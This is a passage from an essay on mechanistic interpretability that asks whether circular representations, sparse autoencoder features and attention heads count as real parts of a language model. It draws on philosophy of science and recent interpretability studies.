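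"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports groups of similar SAE dictionary items in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in which the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months of the year. The horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a circle aren't independent, because fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Neither coordinate means much alone, because the angle determines the day or month, as it determines the hour on a clock.

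To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers then did the following:

1. Find the plane in which the activations for the starting day form a circle.
2. Replace the stream's position in that plane with the point for another day.
3. Replace everything outside the plane with its average over all the problems.
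4. Measure how far the scores move towards the answer for the new day.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as random guessing would. A circle in a model's activations therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can calculate with it.

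The calculation may not happen on the circle. The intervention shows that later layers get the starting day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they add two days by moving around it. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues found that models can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using that circle for the computation. They also found an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers, according to Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026).

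### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the circle is the right unit, does the whole ring mean something, or only seven points on it? Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. The curve is a simple manifold, a shape that looks flat up close. When they steered the model from Monday to Thursday along the curve, its answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they steered along a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

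Steering along the straight line does badly because the middle of the line is far from the point for any day. If the days formed a perfect circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would lie only about a fifth of the way from the centre to the edge. Over four tasks, including months, letters and ages, steering along the curve kept the outputs on average 2.8 times closer to ones the model produces naturally than steering along the straight line did.

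Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, doubt that this shows the ring is continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28 of 32, where the residual stream feeds almost directly into the output scores. When Gupta and colleagues steered the same model at layer 2, its behaviour hardly changed near the point for each day and changed quickly between those points, like a switch with seven positions.

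They also looked for something the gaps might represent. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the representation slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues saw similar shifts, but "very rainy" produced shifts of about the same size. They then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the stream halfway to a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. It moved the stream towards the centre of the ring but kept it near the line for one of the days.

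This is good evidence that the smooth curve between the days is part of the researchers' description and not part of the model's mechanism. This conclusion may not hold for other curves, because there are only seven days to represent. Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small video model on a car in a valley, whose position is continuous. Steering along a curve in the activations moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump.

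### Counting characters and finding rhymes

Gurnee and colleagues, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), studied how a language model decides where to break a line of text. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains, and it represents this count along a curve that ripples through several dimensions. If the counts lay along a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. If each count had its own perpendicular direction, 100 counts would take 100 dimensions. A rippled curve separates neighbours better than a straight line and needs far fewer than 100 dimensions.

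Dictionary features can describe the same curve piece by piece, each active over a range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues consider the two descriptions equivalent in some cases, but say that the pieces impose "a kind of complexity tax" on the interpretation. Williams and colleagues could accept both descriptions, since they reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition and recommend choosing by explanatory purpose. The curve makes it easier to explain how the model detects the end of a line.

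Individual SAE features can also be misleading. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) shows a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "door", from full rhymes through near-rhymes such as "car" to poor rhymes such as "wire". The 23 SAE features that reconstruct the curve have labels like "Words beginning with the prefix 'morph'" and "Human evolutionary history". Someone who read only these labels would probably never guess that the features were related to rhyme. Goodfire picked this example to argue for its own approach, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curved representations for many concepts, and steering along them smoothly changed how a model named colours or described temperatures.

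*From Directions to Regions* (2026) makes a related objection to treating directions as the basic unit. It models activation space as many local regions, each with its own few directions, so the same direction may matter in one region and not in another.

These results are compatible with the idea that a model's state is a sum. The weekday circle lies in a plane, and the model could add a point in that plane to other variables in the usual way. Engels and colleagues keep the sum and allow each term to have several dimensions. The results are a bigger problem for the view that directions are entities, because its defenders would have to say whether the entity is now the plane, the curve or the seven points. The view that directions are properties needs less revision. The angle of a clock's hand is as much a property of the hand as its horizontal extent, and the angle is the one that indicates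 the time.

### Who chases whom

If a model represented a sentence as just the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that models avoid this problem by multiplying vectors. Each word, called a filler, has a vector, and so does each grammatical position, called a role. The tensor product of a filler vector and a role vector is a table of every number in one multiplied by every number in the other. A fixed transformation turns the sum of these tables into an ordinary activation vector, which represents the sentence.

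For example, let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Ignoring the verb, with fillers as rows and roles as columns:

- "Cats chase dogs" gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- "Dogs chase cats" gives a table with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

The tables differ, and multiplying each by the subject's role vector recovers the subject. The first gives (1, 0), or "cats", and the second gives (0, 1), or "dogs".

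To test the proposal, McCoy and colleagues built a second model that can produce only representations of this kind, and trained it to imitate the representations in the network under study. When they fed the imitations to the rest of the network, its behaviour changed little or not at all. The method worked on seven large language models. They also edited a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

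McCoy and colleagues have direct evidence against one possible defense of single directions, which is that the model has one direction for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". They trained the imitating model on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still produced accurate representations of sentences in which the word was the subject. That would be very surprising if each pair had its own direction. With 50,000 words and ten roles, separate directions would also number 500,000, whereas the products need only 50,010 vectors.

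Each product still corresponds to a fixed direction, so a researcher who looked only for directions might find "cats as subject" and "cats as object" without noticing that they share a filler. The filler vector for "cats" is not itself a term in the sum in the stream, although McCoy and colleagues can change the filler without changing the role. The two sentences differ on a printed page in how their words are arranged, but a vector has no words to arrange, so word order has to be another property of the same state.

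## When is a sparse autoencoder feature real enough to count as a part?

Researchers have to find a direction before they can study what it does in a model, and nothing in the activations marks the directions that matter. They mostly search with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that researchers train after the model is finished, and the model runs the same way with or without it. Neurons are part of the model's architecture, but dictionary features belong to the SAE, so anyone who counts a feature as a part of the model's mechanism has to argue for that.

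### What SAE training rewards

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the SAE as two equations. With simpler letters, and h for an activation vector from the model, they are

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. It takes the dot product of h with each row of the matrix E, adds a constant, and applies a function σ that turns most of the results into zero and leaves none of them negative. The list z is the sparse code. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is one item's direction, and the reconstruction ĥ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its entry in z, plus a constant vector c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the loss

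L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes codes that aren't sparse. In early SAEs, S(z) is the sum of the entries of z. Training holds every column of D at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could shrink z and lengthen the columns, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A newer type, the TopK SAE, needs no penalty because it keeps only the *k* largest entries of z.

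This loss does not depend on what the rest of the model does with h. Reconstructing variation that no later layer responds to lowers the loss as much as reconstructing variation that determines the answer. The loss also favors short codes, whether or not their items correspond to variables that the model uses. Researchers hope that the shortest accurate code will consist of the variables that the model uses, which is a reasonable guess but needs testing.

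### Seeing and touching the same table

Glennan's removal test was one way to check that a part is more than a product of how we describe the system. Another is to find the thing by several routes. We can see the edge of a table and feel it in the same place, and this agreement is a reason to think that neither sense is misleading us. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traces the idea back to Aristotle and calls things that pass such tests robust. The procedure has four steps:

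1. Use several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving something.
2. Look for whatever stays the same in the results.
3. Work out which methods and conditions it stays the same across.
4. Explain the cases in which it doesn't.

The argument for trusting robust results is that several independent methods are unlikely to all mislead us. If each of *m* independent methods has a probability *p* of misleading us, the probability that all of them do is *p* to the power *m*. For three methods that each go wrong a fifth of the time, that probability is 0.008.

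Eronen (2015) argues in *Robustness and Reality* that we are justified in believing something is real insofar as scientists can detect, measure, derive, produce or explain things with it in a variety of independent ways. Justification comes in degrees and changes over time, although reality presumably doesn't. For example, physicists have far better grounds for believing in electrons now than they had in the nineteenth century.

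The calculation fails if the methods aren't independent. If all three share one flaw, and that flaw has a 0.2 probability of misleading us, the probability that they all go wrong is still 0.2. Wimsatt calls this illusory robustness. A hundred microscopists using the same stain would have agreed about the Golgi apparatus, but their agreement wouldn't have made Claude and Palade's worry about the stain any less serious.

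Nikita Balagansky and colleagues matched dictionary features between SAEs for neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) later learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random numbers, so some of the matching may come from that shared start.

Eronen also distinguishes robustness of this kind from a weaker kind, in which modellers derive the same result from several simplified models of one system. Such models usually share their main assumptions, so their agreement can't confirm those assumptions. Retraining an SAE tests for something closer to the weaker kind, because every SAE treats activations as sums of a few fixed directions, and agreement among any number of SAEs doesn't test that assumption.

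Philosophers still disagree about how to define independence. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, discusses Jonah Schupbach's account, on which a new method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. This is a practical way to choose tests for SAE features because the rival explanations are fairly clear. A feature might be due to the SAE's random initialization, dictionary size or sparsity penalty, or to patterns in the text that have nothing to do with what the model learned.

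### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. The items in an SAE's dictionary have no natural order, so they matched the items in the two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An item counted as shared if its encoder row and its decoder column both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

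By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 items each, trained on an MLP in the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their items. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 items shared 30%. Even across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's items appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared items are easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, yet the item matched to it in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

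Gerasimov and colleagues ran the test on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, with 16,384 items each, on layer 7 of GPT-2, and counted how often each item's decoder direction reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the items reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

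The unstable items affect the model's predictions less than the stable ones do. Because unstable items are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them, and this still worsened the predictions much less than removing the stable ones did. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable items and 11% of those of stable ones, which suggests that many unstable items respond to bits of spelling.

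An unstable feature seldom reappears when an SAE is trained with a different seed, but the subspace that the unstable features span together does. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, with 80 scattered at random and the other 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. The features they placed in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane about equally well.

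This explains some of the instability without treating it as noise. But the recurring subspace in GPT-2 is large. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues use, it has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole residual stream, so finding it again is much weaker evidence of a specific thing than finding the same item again. They also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

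The result of the seed test depends on the type of SAE. With an older type that penalizes the sum of the entries in z, only 0.3% of the items were unstable and 81% were stable. But these SAEs captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. Researchers can thus get more stable items by accepting a less accurate reconstruction, and an item's stability may be due partly to the method.

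### Einstein and the blue square

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary often has several specific items where a smaller one has one general item. This is called feature splitting. In one early case, an item for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into items for letters, digits and encoded text.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether dictionaries of different sizes approach one correct list. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of items that don't break down further. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 items, by moving items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some added items improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so its dictionary had been incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 items has an item for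 the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 items has nothing like it. Other items made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already had items for the same information and was now adding it twice.

Some items in the larger dictionaries resembled *several* items in the smaller ones, so larger dictionaries don't only split items into more detailed ones, and we can't assume that enlarging them will eventually reach the atoms. The sparsity penalty can produce items that combine others. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" along two perpendicular directions, each at strength 1.

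- With separate items for "blue" and "square", both entries of z are 1, and the penalty is 2λ.
- With one item for "blue square", whose direction runs diagonally between the two, the single entry is √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a coloured shape perfectly with one item for the combination or with separate items for colour and shape, but the combined item has the lower loss because fewer items are active. A small dictionary doesn't have room for an item for every combination. With three colours and three shapes, it needs six items for the colours and shapes separately but nine for the combinations. A large dictionary has room for all nine, so it can learn them even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

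Leask and colleagues then trained a further SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 items. This "meta-SAE" broke an item for Albert Einstein into items for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. These pieces are sensible and resemble the items that smaller SAEs find, but the meta-SAE's items account for only about 55% of the variance across all the decoder directions. The result shows that "Einstein" isn't the smallest unit that an SAE could find. It doesn't show that GPT-2 assembles "Einstein" from these pieces, because an SAE is trained to break whatever it receives into a few components. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

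### A "starts with S" feature that skips "short"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines SAEs that DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 2B and describes a feature that looks like a detector of words starting with S. The feature was active on many such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short".

To find the missing information, Chanin and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, which gave them a direction for "starts with S" without using the SAE. Another item, active on "short" and its variants, had a cosine of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main item's. But its activation on "short" was about five times the main item's usual value, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main item would have. Switching it off made the model much worse at naming the first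 letter. When they first removed the probe's direction from the item, switching off what was left had no significant effect.

They call this absorption. It reduces the penalty in the same way as the "blue square" item. Every "short" starts with S, so the SAE can use one item to represent both the word and its first letter, and leave the general item off. The general item's decoder column still points along "starts with S", but its encoder row now picks out "starts with S, except for 'short'".

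A toy experiment supports this explanation. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data made from four known directions. When the directions were active independently of each other, the SAE recovered all four. When the second could be active only if the first was, the SAE absorbed the first into the second but still recovered the other two. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

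Retraining with a new seed is a poor way to detect this problem, because the new SAE has the same sparsity penalty and is trained on the same words, so a feature could have the same gap in run after run. Looking at the texts that activate a feature most strongly doesn't help either, since the gap consists of texts that don't activate it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, illustrates the problem with a feature that is active on 95% of the words that start with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. If a feature is meant to warn of deception, the 5% it misses could be the cases that matter most.

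*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for a related case, in which a general item replaces specific ones, such as "fruit" replacing "apple", "banana" and "pear". It predicts when this is the cheaper code. Suppose that *k* specific concepts are active together and that each adds a detail of size α to what they have in common. Keeping only the general item leaves an error of α²*k* and costs one penalty of λ, while representing each concept separately leaves no error and costs *k*λ. The two totals are equal when

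λ = α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

With three concepts and α = 0.5, the changeover comes at λ = 0.375, and above that value the general item is favored. The model's activations are the same on both sides of this point, so whether the dictionary contains "apple" can depend on a setting the researchers chose. Newer designs change the form of the dictionary to avoid such problems. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, builds hierarchy into it.

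### Good scores from random weights

Researchers usually test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature by having a language model describe it and then checking how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained SAEs on the activations. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the features scored about the same on this test as those from the trained models.

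Heap and colleagues ran a second control that helps to explain why. A random network still receives the same vector every time the same word occurs, so an SAE can find features that detect particular words, and a description such as "active on the word 'lion'" fits these features very well. When the researchers instead gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. The features in the random networks were also simpler. Only the trained models had features that responded to a wider range of words in later layers.

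A good description therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything, but the control doesn't count against every feature in a trained model. Gerasimov and colleagues ran the seed test on a randomly initialized GPT-2, and the stable share of items fell sharply, so stability distinguishes the trained model from the random one even though descriptions don't.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, each decoder column started in a random direction, and training had to keep its cosine with that direction at 0.8 or higher. For Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. These similar scores are weaker evidence against SAE features than they seem, because the columns could still learn a good deal. A vector with a cosine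 of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that start. When the columns couldn't move at all, the SAE captured only 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal one.

Researchers can test SAEs on artificial data, where they know the true features in advance. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each captured about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) also reports a failure to recover known features that theory suggests are recoverable in principle. So even if a model had a definite list of variables, an SAE could reconstruct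 its activations well while missing most of them.

### Intervening, and asking another method

If changing the activation along a feature's direction changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, the feature isn't merely a pattern in the text. Lindsey and colleagues' swap of "Texas" for "California" is evidence of this kind. So is the experiment on "short", which is especially good evidence because Chanin and colleagues identified which component of the item's direction caused the change.

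Editing scores for whole dictionaries are less informative. In one standard test, researchers replace some of the SAE's feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. Korznikov and colleagues' near-random dictionaries scored 0.73 on this test, and normal ones scored 0.72. A training procedure chooses which features to swap, and with more than 70,000 to choose from, it can probably produce the right change by combining features that mean little individually. In that case, success shows only that the activations contain information about countries, which was not in dispute. Dictionaries whose columns were frozen at their random starting values scored lower, at about 0.6, so the learned directions do contribute something.

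The best evidence would come from a method that doesn't assume sparse sums, such as linear probes, which use labels instead of a sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues found clear matches between probes and SAE items for first letters, though none of the SAEs classified the letters as well as the probes did. The "Texas" step in the Dallas prompt has more independent support, because Arora and colleagues also found it using plain neurons in another company's model. Even so, the two Texas results aren't fully independent, because both teams sorted their items into groups by hand and already knew that Dallas is in Texas.

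| Test | What passing shows | What failing shows | Current result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with a new seed | The item doesn't depend on the SAE's random start | Other items would have described the activations about as well | Two SAEs share 30–42% of their items (Paulo and Belrose); 52% of items recur in nearly all of 96 runs (Gerasimov and colleagues) |
| Change the dictionary's size | The item doesn't depend on how many items the SAE may have | The item may be a blend or a fragment of others | Small dictionaries miss information, and large ones contain combinations (Leask and colleagues) |
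| Look for gaps in firing | The item is active wherever its label applies | Other items carry some of the information | Absorption in every SAE tested (Chanin and colleagues) |
| Randomize the model's weights | The result reflects something that the model learned | The text or the architecture may be enough to produce it | Description scores often fail (Heap and colleagues); seed stability passes in GPT-2 |
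| Randomize the dictionary | The result depends on directions that the SAE learned | Many other dictionaries would have done as well | Near-random directions almost match trained ones on standard scores (Korznikov and colleagues) |
| Intervene on the model | The activation along the item's direction affects the output | The model may not use the item, or other components may compensate | Convincing for some single features, weak for whole-dictionary scores |
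| Use another method | The finding doesn't depend on the assumption of sparse sums | The SAE may have created the item | Good agreement in a few cases, such as first letters and "Texas" |

### Is there one right way to take a network apart?

Many features fail at least one of these tests. One could conclude that such features are artefacts, as Claude and Palade thought the Golgi apparatus was. If a model had its own list of variables, two good measurements should produce the same list, but different SAEs produce different lists. Paulo and Belrose draw a slightly weaker conclusion, that an SAE's features are a useful way of dividing up activation space but not a complete list of what the model uses.

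Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has a single correct list of features. Interpretability researchers often speak of finding a network's "true" features, or the one correct way to divide it up. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is *the* correct level. A nerve cell's firing is a single activity at one level, while at a lower level the opening and closing of ion channels explains how the cell fires. If networks are similar, we should expect feature splitting, and researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene, given what they want to know.

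This is a good answer to the problem of dictionary size. One feature is enough to study whether a model recognizes base64, but studying how it decodes base64 may take three, so neither the smaller nor the larger dictionary is wrong.

Pluralism is a weaker answer to the seed results, because it explains why different questions should have different answers, and a random seed isn't an explanatory aim. Two researchers can ask the same question about the same model, use the same data and settings, and still get dictionaries that share less than half of their items. A pluralist could reply that the dictionaries are equally good descriptions, like the surveyors' two grids, and that may well be right when the unstable items span the same subspace. But then the individual items wouldn't be parts of the model, just as the lines of a grid aren't parts of the field.

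Pluralism about parts doesn't justify accepting features distorted by absorption either. The feature "starts with S, except for 'short'" has its exception because that shortened the autoencoder's code, and it's hard to think of anything a researcher might want to explain for which it would be a better unit than "starts with S".

Pluralists deny that there is one true decomposition, but they can still reject false ones, and the features in them, provided that they apply their own criteria. A country can be divided by river basin or by language, but a map that puts a river in the wrong valley is still wrong. The "starts with S" item fails as a predictor of when the model has information about the first letter. A well-described feature of a random network fails because the network has no learned behaviour for it to explain. An item also fails if changing it doesn't affect the behaviour in question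 and nothing else is compensating.

The criteria are less useful for items that are only second-rate. Franklin-Hall's quarter-neuron supports some predictions and interventions, but fewer than an ion channel does. If we judge parts by how well they serve a purpose, we can reject the quarter-neuron in favor of the ion channel only because somebody has discovered ion channels. Similarly, an SAE feature might still count as a part because nobody has yet found the better unit.

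*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and look for whatever stays the same when the decomposition method changes. It cites the recurring subspaces as an example. Joshi and colleagues argue similarly that evidence usually picks out a class of explanations that fit equally well, not a single one, and that new kinds of experiment can narrow the class. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. If several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, a researcher is entitled to claim only what the dictionaries have in common, which is sometimes an individual feature and sometimes only a subspace.

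Even a feature that passed every test might not be a part. The tests concern a direction and the values that activations take along it, which are better described as a property and its states than as an entity. The feature needn't be any less real for that. Eronen's criterion applies to properties as well as entities, and a later version by the philosopher Mahdi Khalili is specifically about instances of properties. Khalili adds that the evidence must support *only* that property, which is a hard condition to meet for a dictionary item that could have come out differently with another seed. The dictionary item, with its encoder row and decoder column, is a working part of the SAE, not of the model under study.

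## Is an attention head a part or an activity?

Attention heads, unlike dictionary items, belong to the model under study, but researchers describe them in two ways that aren't obviously compatible. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, treat a head as a component, by which they mean anything that adds its output to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe an activity rather than a thing when they write that "the fundamental action of attention heads is moving information".

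### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. To update position *i*, it multiplies the residual stream there by W_Q, which gives a vector called the query. It multiplies the stream at every position *j* up to and including *i* by W_K to get a key, and by W_V to get a value. The score for position *j* is the dot product of the query and that position's key:

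sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

(Real models also divide the score by a constant, and many rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.) The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

Aᵢⱼ = e^sᵢⱼ / (e^sᵢ₁ + … + e^sᵢᵢ)

The head then adds this sum to the stream at position *i*:

headᵢ = Aᵢ₁ W_O W_V x₁ + … + Aᵢᵢ W_O W_V xᵢ

Elhage and colleagues point out that the calculation has two separable halves. W_Q and W_K determine where the head reads, and W_V and W_O determine what it writes after reading there. They call the halves the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit, but "circuit" here means a pair of matrices, not a subgraph of the model.

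Suppose the streams at three positions become (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) after multiplication by W_V and W_O. If the scores are 2, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1, so the attention weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the head's output is about (2.36, 0.11). If a different query makes the scores 0, 2 and 0, the same head's output is about (0.32, 0.79).

The head uses the same matrices in both cases but writes two vectors that point in quite different directions. A neuron can't do this because it has only one output vector.

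### The head, the attending and the record

As a set of matrices, a head meets most of the tests for a part. It persists from one prompt to the next, and its matrices enable it to do what it does. Researchers can switch it off, or edit it without changing how any other head computes its output from its input, as Woodward's modularity condition requires.

Attending and copying are things the head does. "Copying" is more accurate than "moving" because nothing leaves the position the head reads. The two activities are distinct, since one can change while the other stays the same. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. An ordinary induction head continues a repeated sequence. Given "A B … A", it attends from the second A to the B and copies it. Another head uses rhyme. At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because the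 sounds match, and copies the line break just as an ordinary induction head would.

The halves of a head may therefore be parts in their own right, but the four matrices are weaker candidates. Doubling every number in W_Q and halving every number in W_K leaves all the scores unchanged, so the model's behaviour depends on the two matrices together.

In some architectures, the boundary between heads is also less clear. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention methods, describes designs in which some or all of the heads in a layer share keys and values to save memory. Editing the shared key matrix changes where every head in the group attends. Modularity then holds for the group and for each head's own query and output matrices.

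The attention pattern, made up of all the Aᵢⱼ, is a record of one occurrence of attending, not a part or an activity. This is true whether or not the software stores the pattern.

An attention pattern is also easy to misread, because the weights must add up to one and so a head can't attend to nothing. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on extracts from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to "sinks", a broad category that includes line breaks and the first 64 positions of each extract. The most important sink is the marker that opens the text. Attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream, and Oskin treats a head that puts its attention there as doing nothing. In the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the 64 most recent positions did more damage than switching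 the head off. For Machamer, Darden and Craver, activities produce change, so a head can be inactive even when its attention pattern contains a large weight.

### Is "previous-token head" a kind or a role?

Researchers name attention heads after what they do, such as previous-token heads, induction heads and name movers. Such a name could describe a kind of thing, as "valve" does, or a role that something plays on a particular occasion, as "witness" does.

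Some heads fit the first reading. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their attention departs from what one would predict from the words and their usual neighbours. Induction heads and name movers depend much more on context than previous-token heads, which rank near the bottom because they attend one position back whatever the text is about. That is a fixed disposition, and "previous-token head" is a reasonable name for the heads that have it.

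In other cases, a head may fit its label only by coincidence. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continued with "Sally". Several heads had copied information from the first "Aunt" to the next word, "Sally", as previous-token heads would. But their attention scores came mostly from a match between "first name" features on "Sally" and "title preceding name" features on "Aunt". If that were the whole explanation, these heads would be finding titles, which happen to come just before names. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, so the question is open. They label heads by their role on one prompt, and expect most heads to have other roles elsewhere.

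Oskin's census suggests that few heads stick to one pattern. Oskin sorted each head's attention, apart from sinks, into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one. Attending to the previous token was the leading operation for 214 heads. But by Oskin's measure, only one head was nearly pure, while 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head's leading operation accounted for 23% of its attention.

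This is weaker evidence of many jobs than it looks, because most of the operations are defined by distance. A head that always attends from a name to the title before it would attend one word back from "Sally" in "Aunt Sally" and two words back from "Sue" in "Aunt Mary Sue", and these would count as different operations in the census. Labels based on closer study can be wrong too. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reclassified one of its heads as a general "prefix-attention" head, and found that it wasn't a strong detector of repeated words either.

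### A head that handles years, long words and line breaks

Luger and colleagues have a clearer case of a head with several jobs. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. When they looked at what it did in ordinary text, they found two more behaviours:

- The model's tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first.
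- It splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends between those pieces as well.

Different words can produce similar activations, so the head's matrices might have been performing the same operation in all three behaviours. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. Each plot showed three separate clusters. When the team varied the year in a fixed prompt, however, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, a cut-off that nothing in the earlier analysis had suggested.

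Luger and colleagues studied another head because it selects answers to multiple-choice questions, and found that it was also active in dialogue and sentiment classification. In each example, the head found content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it. Their best guess is that this head has one general job, but they don't yet have a description of that job precise enough to test.

Multi-purpose heads seem to be common. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examined 50 phenomena in four translation models and found "general-purpose" heads that helped with several relations between words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that ablating, or switching off, such a head disrupts unrelated functions together, so the damage shows that the head matters but not what it does.

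A head can have several jobs and still be a part, just as a mitochondrion can. Heads are better suited to having several jobs than neurons are, because a head can write the results of different jobs in different directions, and later components can read them separately. A neuron with two unrelated jobs adds the same vector for both, so later components need other neurons to determine which job it was doing.

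### Why the head attends to "banana"

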